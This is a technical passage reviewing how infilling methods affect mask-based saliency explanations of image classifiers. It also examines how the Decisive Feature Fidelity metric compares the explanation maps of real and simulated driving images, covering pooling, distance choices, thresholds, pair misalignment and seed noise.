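| Noise | 4.4% |

Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but it isn't necessarily the best infill, because the low figure may reflect both the bird's removal and artefacts from the noise that disturb the classifier. The 8.9 per cent accuracy for inpainting is also ambiguous. The inpainting network may have restored part of the bird, the outline may have missed some feathers, or the classifier may have guessed the species from its habitat.

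### Filling from the surroundings

More sophisticated infillers use the unmasked pixels. The simplest one in Chang and colleagues' comparison gives each masked pixel the average colour of the unmasked pixels in a 15-by-15 window around it. The infill matches the surrounding colours at the border, so it adds no hard edge, but it has no texture. In a large solid hole, the window around a pixel more than seven pixels from the border contains no unmasked pixels to average. With a scattered mask, the method can restore what it should remove. If half the pixels of a lane line remain, for example, averaging them produces a fainter line.

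A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. If it trains on images with holes, it learns to fill them in. Chang and colleagues used the network's average prediction because it worked better than random samples. This average tends to look blurred because it blends many plausible ways to fill the hole.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) give sharper results. One network generates the infill, and a second learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which trains the first to produce more realistic output. Chang and colleagues used a GAN that continues the surrounding texture into the hole. It can continue the wrong texture, for instance by extending a hedge across a gap where there should be road.

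They then tested six infillers in FIDO under the preservation objective. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, they measured how much of each marked region fell outside the human-drawn box around the object, and treated a larger share as a sign of more artefacts. The GAN infiller gave the smallest share. The measure is only a proxy, because it also counts real evidence outside the box, such as the net around the tench, as an artefact.

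A larger test on 50,000 images gave a less tidy result. It used two scores, and lower is better for both. The box error is the same rate of mismatch with human-drawn boxes that they used to compare cut-offs. The saliency metric crops the image to the box around the map, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. The score is

log(max(area, 0.05)) − log p,

where *area* is the box's share of the image and *p* is the classifier's probability for the correct class. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low score.

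| Infiller | Box error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN did worst on the first score and best on the second. Its maps are compact, and a box around just a goose's head overlaps poorly with a box around the whole goose. Chang and colleagues therefore consider the box error a poor test of a map. Their view is reasonable, since a fixed box in the centre of every image, with no explainer, had an error of 46.9 per cent, lower than that of five of the six infillers.

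But a compact map isn't necessarily a better one, because its size can depend partly on what the GAN is able to fill in. If the GAN can rebuild a goose's body from its head, a preservation search needs to keep only the head.

Another experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that this could happen. They masked random pixels in 1,000 images and filled them with each method. The classifier gave the correct class a much higher probability with the VAE and the GAN than with average colour, blur or noise. They counted this as a success, because random gaps shouldn't remove the object. In a mask search, however, the same ability can hide evidence. FIDO starts with about half the pixels kept at random, so every lane edge is still partly visible and a strong infiller can rebuild it.

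### Three explainers with and without inpainting

Agarwal and Nguyen added the same GAN to three explainers and otherwise changed them as little as possible. The first explainer slides a grey square across the image and records how far the classifier's probability falls at each position. The second, LIME, divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar pixels), greys out random sets of them, and fits a linear model that estimates how much each superpixel contributes to the output. The third is Fong and Vedaldi's mask search.

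In preliminary tests, for which the paper shows no data, the GAN didn't make the original mask search more accurate. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this to the search's instability and to its sparsity and smoothness penalties, which limit the infill's influence. They therefore built a version without the penalties. It starts with an empty mask and adds the two pixels with the strongest gradients at each step until the classifier's probability reaches chance.

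They evaluated the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the box error and a deletion score. To compute the deletion score, they blanked out pixels in order of importance and took the area under the curve of the classifier's probability. A lower score means the probability fell faster.

| Explainer | Box error, original infill | Box error, GAN | Deletion score, original infill | Deletion score, GAN |
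|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Modified mask search | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

All the scores improved, but some gains were very small. The GAN lowered the box error of the modified mask search by 0.37 percentage points, or about seven images out of 2,000. Redesigning the search had a much larger effect, since the original version had an error of 29.35 per cent. The deletion score also has a weakness, because it replaces pixels with a constant value, the kind of crude infill that the paper criticises.

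The GAN also made no clear difference to LIME on the saliency metric. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that superpixels are so coarse that LIME marks mostly the same ones with or without the GAN. When they repeated LIME with different random samples, the GAN made the maps more consistent on average, but less consistent on a group of images that mostly showed birds and medium-sized objects. They think the GAN is worse at filling in such images.

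Agarwal and Nguyen's results also complicate Chang and colleagues' preference for preservation over deletion. They used the GAN for both tasks on 50 bird photographs. The results looked realistic when the GAN replaced the bird, but when it had to generate the background around a bird, it put feathers and beaks there. The GAN had learned to fill holes in a scene, whereas preservation requires it to generate nearly the whole scene from one object.

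This is a good reason to prefer deletion with this particular GAN. The paper's further evidence is that the modified search outperformed FIDO, with a box error of 24.03 per cent against 27.9. But the two methods differ in more than their objective, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. (FIDO's error was 57.0 per cent in the original paper, which used a fixed cut-off for the maps, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best cut-off on separate images. Box errors from different papers are hardly comparable.)

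### Knockoffs and the charge of over-regularisation

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* that an infiller which predicts the masked pixels very well can suppress real evidence along with the artefacts. They call this over-regularisation.

An alternative from statistics is the knockoff, an artificial copy of a variable that resembles the original in its relations to the other variables, so that swapping the two leaves the overall distribution unchanged. It is also as uncorrelated with the original as possible and adds no information about the label. For an image, this means filling the masked region with content that looks typical of the dataset but doesn't repeat what was there.

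To make a knockoff image, Popescu and colleagues set one pixel to zero, pass the image through a VAE and take that pixel's value from the reconstruction. They repeat this on the partly altered image, one pixel at a time, until they have replaced every pixel. They make one knockoff per image and reuse it throughout the FIDO search. The infill therefore doesn't depend on the mask, and the visible parts of an object can't help to restore the masked parts.

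A test of the idea used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. With an inpainting VAE, the maps often marked only a few pixels at the ends or curves of a digit, whereas with knockoffs they tended to mark whole strokes, including those that would have to be added to turn a 3 into an 8.

At a cut-off of 0.5 under preservation, the average saliency metric over 2,966 digit images was −0.391 for knockoffs and −0.334 for the VAE. The knockoffs' small advantage comes from a few classes, such as the digit 3, where they scored −0.340 and the VAE scored 0.739. The VAE did better on six of the ten classes.

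Popescu and colleagues conclude that missed evidence increased. Their argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't measure the increase directly. Nobody knows exactly which pixels the classifier uses, and the saliency metric gives compact regions better scores without counting the important pixels that a map leaves out.

Knockoffs can also fail, because the knockoff of a 3 is sometimes just another typical 3. The replacement then leaves the decisive strokes in place, and the map doesn't show what would have to change. On a classifier that distinguished only 5 from 6, some of the knockoff maps were noisier than the VAE's and hard to interpret. The paper leaves natural photographs for future work, and generating knockoffs pixel by pixel would take far more computation for a road scene than for a small digit.

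### How a modern inpainter rebuilds an object from its rim

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) shows an inpainter restoring a masked object. The paper uses LIME with LaMa, an inpainting network that can draw on the entire image when it fills a large hole. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left thin traces of them along its border. LaMa used these traces to rebuild the fruit, and the inpainted image closely resembled the original. With a larger mask that also covered the traces, LaMa filled the area with background.

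Their remedy is to expand each superpixel by a fixed number of pixels before inpainting. In one example, the classifier's confidence stayed high after LaMa filled the original superpixel but dropped sharply when the mask extended eight pixels further. The appropriate margin depends on the image size. Eight pixels is a small border on a large photograph but about an eighth of the height of the steering model's 66-pixel-high input in the driving studies. A mask with that margin around a lane line would also remove much of the road next to it.

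Lindl and colleagues also give an example where simple infills fail. They tried eight rules for choosing the replacement colour in a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black, the superpixel's own average and the average of its neighbours. None of these rules led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important region, but infilling with LaMa did.

The table compares ordinary LIME, LIME with the older GAN and LIME with LaMa on 100 images, giving the average saliency metric for each margin.

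| Infill in LIME | No margin | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixel's average colour | −1.625 | – | – | – |
| Older GAN | −1.637 | −1.699 | −1.647 | −1.744 |
| LaMa | −1.766 | −1.816 | −1.733 | −1.692 |

LaMa with a three-pixel margin had the best average score. It beat ordinary LIME by 0.19, which is small given that the middle half of LaMa's scores spanned a range of 1.07 across images. Wider margins made LaMa's scores worse, perhaps because masking each enlarged superpixel also erased part of its neighbours.

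The better infill also made the maps slightly less repeatable. Over ten runs per image, agreement between the rankings of the top ten superpixels was 0.889 for ordinary LIME, 0.852 for LaMa and 0.723 for the older GAN, where 1 is complete agreement. The researchers think this is likely because the enlarged superpixels overlap and because an inpainter's output depends on which other superpixels are missing. The same patch can be filled with grass in one trial and part of a rebuilt object in the next, whereas a constant colour gives it the same replacement every time.

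### Diffusion inpainting

Diffusion models can generate more varied and detailed content than the older networks, and a text prompt can control what they put in the gap. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use this to test other explainers' maps. They mask the 10 to 50 per cent of the image that a map ranks highest and prompt Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to fill the gap with the classifier's second most likely class. A map scores only if the prediction changes to that class, rather than to another such as "jigsaw puzzle".

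Explainers often scored well on cruder tests because of artefacts. Cohen and colleagues show that blurring or deleting random pixels can change a prediction even when most of the object is still visible. They therefore measured how far real explainers scored above random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Infill in the test | ResNet | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
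| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The choice of infill also changed which explainer ranked highest. On these three networks, the top method in the crude tests was SmoothGrad, a gradient method whose maps scatter importance across the image. Methods with more compact maps ranked higher in the diffusion test. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the diffusion test had no clear advantage over blur or average colour.

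Like gradient-guided edits, the prompt adds new evidence, so the prediction may change for reasons other than the loss of the old object. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50 per cent because, with larger gaps, the model often reaches the target class by adding another object. An inpainter without a prompt avoids this problem, but it could restore the original object, as LaMa did with the rose hips.

Diffusion also has practical limits. Stable Diffusion handles scattered single pixels poorly, so Cohen and colleagues mask patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They also had to exclude classes that it couldn't draw recognisably, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ResNet and VGG. Their prompt uses the second most likely class, and a model that predicts steering angles has no such class. A mask search also takes far more computation than their test, with about 300 rounds of inpainting per image instead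 of ten.

### What a realism score can establish

Papers often defend an infill by showing that the altered images are statistically close to real ones. A common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs a neural network on two sets of images and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of its internal features:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Lindl and colleagues measured the distance between a set of 10,000 photographs and a set of 50,000 altered versions of them. Identical sets have a distance of 0. Among the methods for replacing masked pixels, the distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for the superpixel's average colour and 56.5 for the older GAN.

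These numbers don't measure whether LaMa removed anything. An infiller that restored every masked object perfectly would reproduce the original photographs and score 0, but an explainer using it would find no important regions. Realism didn't predict the quality of the maps either, since the older GAN had a much worse FID than average colour but scored slightly better on the saliency metric.

An X-ray study shows the same limit. In *Falcon*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of baggage scans to train and test models that look for the separated parts of a bomb. To create scans with a part missing, they covered the part with background texture from the same scan. They then compared the results with real scans and with scans in which they replaced the part with zeros. Lower values mean the images are closer to real ones.

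| Images compared with real scans | Feature distance (FID) | Shift in brightness | Mismatch at the mask's border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real scans | 4.08 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Part replaced with zeros | 32.74 | 0.094 | 0.486 |
| Part replaced with background texture | 6.72 | 0.023 | 0.061 |

The table is good evidence that background texture is a much more realistic infill than zeros, but not that the texture has no effect on a model. The mismatch at the border is still about twice that between real scans, and a network can be sensitive to differences that barely affect an average over whole images. In this dataset, the infill also appears exactly where a part is missing, so a model could learn to recognise the infill instead of the absence of the part.

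Testing whether a model reacts to the infill requires running the model. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a 53-by-53-pixel square over 1,000 images and measured the effect only at positions outside the object's bounding box. The classifier's probability changed by 0.09 on average when the square was filled with grey and by 0.04 when the GAN filled it. Some of that change may come from covering real evidence in the background, but the larger change with grey suggests that the infill itself had an effect.

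A cleaner test for the steering model would mask a patch of plain asphalt and fill it with more asphalt. The patch contains almost no evidence about steering, so any sizeable change in the angle would suggest an artefact. A separate test for restoration would mask a lane line and check whether the infill contains a line.

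## How are the maps of a matched pair pooled and compared?

Once the explainer has run on both images of a matched pair, the analyst has two decisive maps and needs one number for how far apart they are. Decisive Feature Fidelity gets that number in six steps, with M for a decisive map, x_r for the photograph and x_s for its synthetic partner:

1. Explain each image separately, K times, with a new seed for each run. Neither search uses the other image or its mask.
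2. Average the K maps of each image: M̄(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ Mₖ(x).
3. Lay a grid of 16 by 16 cells over each averaged map and take the mean of the pixels in every cell. This gives a pooled map M̃(x) with 256 values.
4. Compute the mean squared difference between the two pooled maps: DFF = (1/256) · Σ_c (M̃(x_r)_c − M̃(x_s)_c)², where c runs over the cells.
5. Compare DFF with a threshold ε. The pair passes if its DFF is no larger than ε.
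6. Repeat this for all pairs in a held-out set and report the pass rate, which is the share of pairs that pass.

Averaging over seeds makes a mask's intermediate values ambiguous. If a cell has a value of 0.5, every run may have half replaced it, or half of the runs may have replaced it completely while the others left it alone. The two follow-up studies don't have this ambiguity because they use a single search per image and skip step 2.

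### What pooling keeps and what it loses

In *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues chose a compact 16 by 16 grid to suit models with different input sizes. The steering model takes 200 by 66 pixels and YOLOP takes 640 by 384, but the pooled maps for both have 256 values.

Pooling also makes the comparison less sensitive to small misalignments. Suppose the mask marks a lane edge two pixels wide, and the same edge lies two pixels further right in the synthetic image. The two maps share no marked pixels, but after pooling they are identical as long as the edge stays in the same column of cells.

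The grid tolerates sideways shifts better than vertical ones, because a cell on the steering model's input is 12.5 pixels wide but only about 4 pixels high. A thin upright line that shifts sideways by two pixels crosses a cell border in about 16 per cent of positions (2 / 12.5). A thin level line that shifts up by two pixels crosses one in about 48 per cent (2 / 4.125). Tilting the camera is therefore much more likely than turning it to move a line into a different cell.

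Small objects add very little to DFF, because averaging over a cell shrinks their values and squaring shrinks them again. On a full frame of 1248 by 376 pixels, a cell covers 78 by 23.5 pixels, or 1,833 pixels. If the model depends on a distant traffic sign of 12 by 12 pixels and the mask replaces all of it, the cell's average is only 144 / 1,833 = 0.079. If the sign doesn't matter in the synthetic image, the difference adds 0.079² / 256, or about 0.000024, to DFF. A patch of sky that fills four cells with a value of 0.2 in one map and 0 in the other adds 0.000625, about 26 times as much.

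Pooling can also hide a real change in what the model depends on. Near the horizon, the far end of a lane edge and the foot of a building may fall in the same cell. If the model switches from relying on one to relying on the other, the cell's average stays the same.

A coarser grid usually gives a smaller distance, because differences in opposite directions cancel inside a cell before the squaring. It can never give a larger distance if each large cell consists of whole smaller cells of equal size. A threshold set on one grid therefore does not carry over to another. With a single cell covering the whole image, DFF would compare only the overall strength of the two maps, not where the evidence lies.

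Safaei and colleagues tested the choice of grid in *Mechanism Parity*. They took 36 photographs with synthetic partners from ten image generators, recomputed the decisive maps at full resolution, and pooled them to 8, 16, 24 and 32 cells per side. For each of the three frozen models, the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), varied by no more than 0.04 across the grids. It stayed near 0.23 for steering, −0.20 for drivable area and 0 for lane lines. DFF also ranked the ten generators in nearly the same order on every grid. Kendall's τ with the order on the 16-by-16 grid was at least 0.86, so at most three of the 45 pairs of generators swapped places.

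Those two results evidently don't depend on the grid. The test is weaker evidence about small objects. Even the finest of the four grids has cells of about 39 by 12 pixels on a full frame, so the distant sign would still fill less than a third of its cell, and a correlation over hundreds of images would barely change if a few signs were missed. The maps also came from the pixel-perturbation explainer, and the grid might affect masks with sharp edges differently.

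### Relocation and magnitude

Two maps can differ because the evidence lies in different places or because one map is stronger overall, and DFF adds the two differences together. In a 2 by 2 example, the photograph's pooled map has the values 0.8 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.1 and 0 in the bottom row, so most of the evidence is at the top left. The table compares this map with four possible maps of the synthetic image. In the normalised version, the analyst first divides each map by its total so that its values sum to one.

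| Map of the synthetic image | Values | DFF | DFF after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence moved to the top right | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Same places, half the strength | 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Moved and half the strength | 0.05, 0.4, 0.05, 0 | 0.164 | 0.245 |
| Blank | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.165 | undefined |

For the moved map, two cells differ by 0.7, so DFF is (0.49 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.245. Both maps already sum to one, so normalising changes nothing. For the halved map, DFF is (0.16 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) / 4, or about 0.041, and normalising makes the maps identical. Normalising therefore removes a difference in magnitude but preserves a relocation.

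The lower two rows show that the raw distance can favor fainter maps. Moving the evidence gives a distance of 0.245, but moving and halving it gives 0.164, even though the second map is the worse match. A blank map also gives a lower distance than the moved one. If the explainer tends to produce faint maps on rendered images, for example because its search often stalls there, the raw distance can make relocation look smaller than it is.

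Differences in magnitude can also matter. With the pixel-perturbation explainer, a stronger map means that the search had to change the pixels more to move the output. If a steering model relies on the same lane edges in both domains but its output is much harder to change in the simulator, it behaves differently there, and an engineer would want to know. But a single number can't distinguish this from a change in which regions the model relies on.

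In *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues measured how strongly DFF is related to changes in a map's total (magnitude) and to changes in how that total is distributed across the image (relocation). Across the three frozen models, the rank correlation of DFF was between 0.50 and 0.75 with the change in total, and between 0.13 and 0.86 with the distance between normalised maps. Magnitude mattered more for YOLOP's drivable area, and relocation mattered more for steering and lane lines. A high DFF therefore mainly reflects magnitude in some models and relocation in others, even with the same explainer and images.

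The researchers also checked whether magnitude explained one of their main findings, that output agreement is a poor predictor of DFF. They replaced the raw distance first with the normalised one and then with a cosine distance. The correlations with output agreement changed by less than 0.05 for every model, so the finding doesn't depend on magnitude. The choice of distance still matters for individual pairs. Where raw and normalised distances correlate at only 0.13, they give nearly unrelated rankings of the pairs, and an engineer who sends the worst twenty scenes for manual review would select quite different scenes depending on the distance used.

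### Other distances between maps

In *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues give three reasons for using the mean squared difference: it treats both images alike, it preserves magnitude, and it penalises large changes more than small ones. They apply it to averages by scene class, but the reasons also hold for grid cells. Other distances are designed to drop some of this information.

Cosine distance treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. It doesn't depend on the maps' overall strength, so in the example it is 0 for the halved map and about 0.74 for the moved map, whether or not the moved map is also halved. Like the squared difference, it is determined mostly by the strong cells.

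Rank correlation uses only the order of the cells from weakest to strongest. This protects it from a few extreme values but makes it a poor fit for sparse maps. Suppose 20 of the 256 cells hold all the evidence, and the other 236 have tiny values that depend on noise. About 85 per cent of pairs then consist of two nearly empty cells, so most of the order is due to noise. Two maps that mark the same 20 cells could still get a mediocre score.

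None of these measures takes into account which cells are neighbours. If the photograph's evidence fills a single cell, the synthetic image's evidence fills a single cell next to it, and both values are 1, DFF is 2 / 256 (about 0.008). It would be the same if the second cell were on the far side of the image. Normalising doesn't fix this, and the cosine distance is 1 in both cases.

A transport distance takes position into account. It is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of evidence moved times the distance in cells. Moving one unit to the next cell takes 1 unit of work, and moving it from one end of a 16-cell row to the other takes 15. In the 2-by-2 example, 0.7 units have to move one cell, so the distance is 0.7. The standard version needs both maps to have the same total, so the analyst has to normalise them first and loses the magnitude. A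 transport distance can also understate an important change, because evidence that moves only a short way, such as from a lane edge to the grass beside it, adds little to the distance.

In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) adapted ten metrics for comparing maps from research on predicting where people look in a picture. They used them to compare the heatmaps of eight explainers with those of a network that produces its own explanations, on microscope images of lymph nodes. They classify some metrics as location-based, including the mean squared difference, and the others as distribution-based. The three distribution-based metrics are linear correlation, a similarity score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

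The similarity score normalises both maps to sum to 1 and adds up the smaller of the two values in each cell, so identical maps score 1 and maps without overlap score 0. The moved map in the example scores 0.3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts another. It becomes infinite if a cell has evidence in the reference map and none in the other, which would happen very often with sparse masks unless the analyst first added a small constant to every cell. It also depends on which map is used as the reference.

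Amorim and colleagues could accept such asymmetry because they treated the self-explaining network's map as correct. A matched pair has no map known to be correct. The photograph is the natural reference for judging a simulator, but its decisive map comes from the same imperfect explainer as the simulated image's map.

When comparing two domains, it makes sense to report both the raw DFF and a normalised distance, and to add a transport distance if the pairs are not well aligned. If a pair's DFF and normalised distance are high but its transport distance is low, the evidence has probably moved by only about one cell.

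### Where the thresholds come from

A DFF of 0.05 can't be judged good or bad on its own, so the driving study that uses mask-and-infill sets its thresholds from the data. It splits its 2,126 matched pairs into 1,701 for calibration and 425 held out. The thresholds for each frozen model are the 90th and 95th percentiles of DFF on the calibration pairs. The last column of the table gives the square root of the 95th percentile, which is the typical difference between two corresponding cells at that threshold.

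| Frozen model | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Typical cell difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.29 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | 0.570 | 0.699 | 0.84 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.86 |

By construction, 95 per cent of the calibration pairs pass the 95th-percentile threshold, however bad the simulator is. If a faulty renderer made every distance ten times as large, the recalibrated threshold would also be ten times as large, and the same pairs would pass. For output agreement, the study instead uses a fixed threshold, a similarity of at least 0.7, so a poor simulator can fail on nearly every image.

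A percentile threshold is informative only when the analyst keeps it fixed and applies it to something new, such as the next version of the renderer. A high pass rate then means that the new version is no worse than the old one was on most calibration pairs, though both versions may still be poor.

The held-out pairs are a weaker test than the term implies. The study reports a split by scene, but 1,701 is 80 per cent of 2,126 to the nearest whole pair, and a split that kept all five scenes intact would produce that figure only by coincidence. If the researchers instead divided the frames within each scene, many held-out frames have a nearly identical neighbour in the calibration set, and a pass rate close to 95 per cent is almost guaranteed.

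Holding out whole scenes shows how much a threshold can shift. In *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues used three scenes to set thresholds on their distance between scene classes, then tested them on the other two. For the drivable area, the 90th percentile was 0.000399 on the calibration scenes and 0.000167 on the held-out ones. The held-out scenes were easier, and more than 95 per cent of their pairs passed the threshold that 90 per cent of the calibration pairs had passed. For steering, the 90th percentile was slightly higher on the held-out scenes, at 0.000436 against 0.000406. The researchers call such thresholds operational summaries of one split, not safety guarantees.

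The choice of percentile also affects the pass rate. *Mechanism Parity* gives pass rates for ten generators, which each produced a synthetic partner for the same 96 photographs. On the steering model at the 75th percentile, 59 of the 96 images from the weakest generator passed, against 83 from the most stable one. At the more lenient 95th percentile, 88 and 95 passed. Safaei and colleagues class the weakest generator as failed because its images bear so little resemblance to their targets, yet more than nine tenths of them passed at this threshold. They recommend manually reviewing any generator whose pass rate depends this strongly on the cut-off.

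A better basis for the threshold, which the first study also suggests, is the distance between matched real pairs, such as photographs of the same stretch of road from two drives in similar light. If the threshold were the 95th percentile of those distances, a synthetic image that passed would be about as close to its photograph as a second photograph usually is. A bad simulator couldn't loosen the threshold, because only real images would be used to set it. Such pairs are hard to collect because the traffic always differs between drives, and their misalignment would make the threshold somewhat too loose.

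### What a distance of 0.736 would require

The two YOLOP thresholds are large for a method that looks for small masks. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two cells can't exceed the sum of their values, so DFF can't exceed the sum of the two maps' averages. A DFF of 0.736 therefore requires the areas replaced by the two masks to add up to at least 73.6 per cent of an image. For example, each mask could cover about 37 per cent with no overlap, or one could cover about three quarters while the other is blank. Five per cent of the calibration pairs for lane lines have a DFF above 0.736.

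Such pairs could exist if the search often ran out of control in one domain and stalled in the other, but a sparsity penalty shouldn't produce that pattern. The steering threshold of 0.087 doesn't raise this doubt, because two separate masks of about 4.4 per cent each would reach it.

A more ordinary explanation is that the researchers rescaled the maps before comparing them. The paper doesn't state the normalisation and refers readers to its code repository. Different normalisations have very different consequences on a 16-by-16 grid.

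| Scaling of each pooled map | Largest possible DFF | Meaning of a DFF of 0.736 |
|---|---|---|
| None, values from 0 to 1 | 1 | Typical cell difference of 0.86 |
| Divided by its total | 0.0078 | Impossible |
| Shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 | 4 | Correlation of 0.63 between the maps |

For the last row, if each map has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the mean squared difference is 2 − 2r, where r is the linear correlation between the maps. A difference of 0.736 then gives r = 0.63, and the steering threshold of 0.087 gives r = 0.96. Both correlations are plausible for two images of one scene, but this doesn't show that the researchers standardised their maps. Dividing each map by its largest value instead would keep the 0-to-1 range but could turn a faint, diffuse map into one with high values nearly everywhere.

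If the maps were standardised, the halved map in the 2-by-2 example would have a distance of 0, so DFF would measure only relocation, whereas with raw masks it would also include magnitude. Until the scaling is known, readers can't tell whether a high DFF in the first study means that the evidence moved or that it became weaker.

The values in *Mechanism Parity* are far smaller. For its baseline generator, Safaei and colleagues report an average DFF of 0.000238 for steering, 0.000150 for drivable area and 0.0000127 for lane lines. The values are smaller because they come from the pixel-perturbation explainer, whose maps record small changes in brightness instead of mask values. They don't mean that the synthetic images were hundreds of times more faithful.

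The same caution applies within a single study. Safaei and colleagues compare DFF only between images for the same frozen model, because the searches for steering and for YOLOP have different settings. The low steering threshold in the first study is therefore not evidence that the steering model transfers better to the simulator than YOLOP does.

### Misaligned pairs

The 2-by-2 example also shows how much a misaligned pair can inflate DFF. Suppose the model relies on a parked car in both domains, but the simulator has placed the car one cell too far to the right. The maps are then those in the top row of the table, and the DFF of 0.245 comes entirely from the misplaced car.

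The shift is larger for closer objects. In a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, an object Z metres away that stands d metres too far to the side appears 720 · d / Z pixels from where it should be. A car misplaced by half a metre shifts by 36 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, nearly half the width of a cell on a full KITTI frame, but by 9 pixels at 40 metres. Timing errors also shift objects. If the synthetic frame is a tenth of a second late, a car crossing the road at 10 metres per second has moved by a metre, or 72 pixels at a distance of 10 metres.

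Pairing error therefore varies by scene, so an analyst can't subtract it as a constant. It is larger at a busy intersection than on an empty forest road, and a ranking of scenes by DFF may partly be a ranking by nearby traffic. Its effect also depends on how well the maps agreed before the shift. If they agreed perfectly, a shift can only increase the distance between them. If the model relied on different objects in the two images, a shift may as easily reduce the distance as increase it. Misalignment thus tends to make good pairs harder to distinguish from bad ones.

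Differences in image size can cause a subtler error. The frozen model's preprocessing shrinks every frame to the same input size, so two frames of slightly different widths shrink by different factors, and a lane edge near the right border ends up in different columns. *Mechanism Parity* avoids this by using only pairs with identical dimensions. Safaei and colleagues also padded each frame before passing it to the generator, then cropped the result back to the original size, to avoid stretching.

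*C-DFF* recommends recording the quality of each pairing before computing any distance, and expects that future datasets will need a filter for bad pairs. An analyst could also measure directly how much misalignment affects DFF by shifting a photograph a few pixels, running the explainer on both versions and computing the DFF between them. The scene and the model's evidence are essentially the same in both versions, so any DFF beyond the ordinary variation between seeds comes from the shift.

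Without such a check, pairing error also affects the thresholds. Poorly aligned calibration pairs have larger distances, which raise the 95th percentile. A well-aligned pair may then fall below the threshold even though the model has switched from relying on the lane edges to relying on the skyline.

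## How much of the difference comes from the random seed?

Two identical copies of a photograph can have a positive DFF if the explainer uses a different seed for each. This random variation also affects every comparison between a photograph and its simulated copy, so part of the measured distance may come from the seeds rather than the simulator.

### Where chance enters

A mask-and-infill search can involve chance at several points:

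- The search may start from a random mask. When several masks would work, the starting point can decide which one the search finds. Fong and Vedaldi's central disc and FIDO's uniform probability of 0.5 avoid this.
- The search may sample masks along the way, as FIDO does.
- The infiller may sample its content. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same hole in a road can receive clean asphalt in one run and a shadow in the next.
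- The order of the changes can affect the result. If an early step happens to replace the left lane edge and this is enough to change the angle, the search has no reason to replace the right one. GPUs can also add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences may grow over hundreds of steps even when the seed stays the same.

Training the vision model also involves a seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this source of variation from the explainer's own. SHAP uses random background samples to divide a prediction among the input features. The study varies the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then varies the background samples with the trained model fixed, which shows whether the model or the explainer needs stabilising. With a frozen model, only the explainer's variation remains, but the result applies to one trained network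 and not to its architecture in general.

The synthetic image can depend on a seed too. In *Mechanism Parity*, each of the ten diffusion generators made one image per photograph. Another seed would have given a somewhat different image and perhaps a different map. Averaging over the explainer's seeds doesn't remove this variation.

### The noise floor

For one cell of the 16-by-16 grid, let *a* be the average value on the photograph over infinitely many seeds, and let *b* be the same average on the synthetic image. A single run gives *a* plus an error with variance σ_A² on the photograph, and *b* plus an error with variance σ_B² on the synthetic image. Averaging K independent runs on each image divides both variances by K.

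The difference between the two averaged values is then (a − b) plus the difference between two averaged errors. Squaring it produces (a − b)², the squared difference between the errors, and a cross term. The cross term is zero on average because the errors are. If the errors on the two images are independent, their variances add up:

expected squared distance = (a − b)² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K

DFF averages this over all 256 cells. The last term is the noise floor, the distance that remains on average when *a* equals *b* in every cell.

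Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 per cell on both images, so each variance is 0.04. The noise floor is then 0.08 with one seed and 0.01 with eight. In the table, the photograph's standard deviation stays at 0.2 while the synthetic image's is lower or higher, and the long-run maps are identical in every case.

| Standard deviation on the synthetic image | Expected DFF, 1 seed | Expected DFF, 8 seeds |
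|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.130 | 0.016 |

A noisier domain therefore looks more different. If a renderer produces busy textures, the search might find many equally good masks, and the renderer would get a worse DFF than a plainer one for this reason alone. An update that made the search more consistent would lower DFF without making the evidence the model uses any closer to what it uses in the photograph.

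The number of seeds also affects pass rates. If an engineer sets the threshold with eight seeds and later uses one to save time, every distance in the example rises by 0.07 on average, and pairs start to fail even though the simulator hasn't changed.

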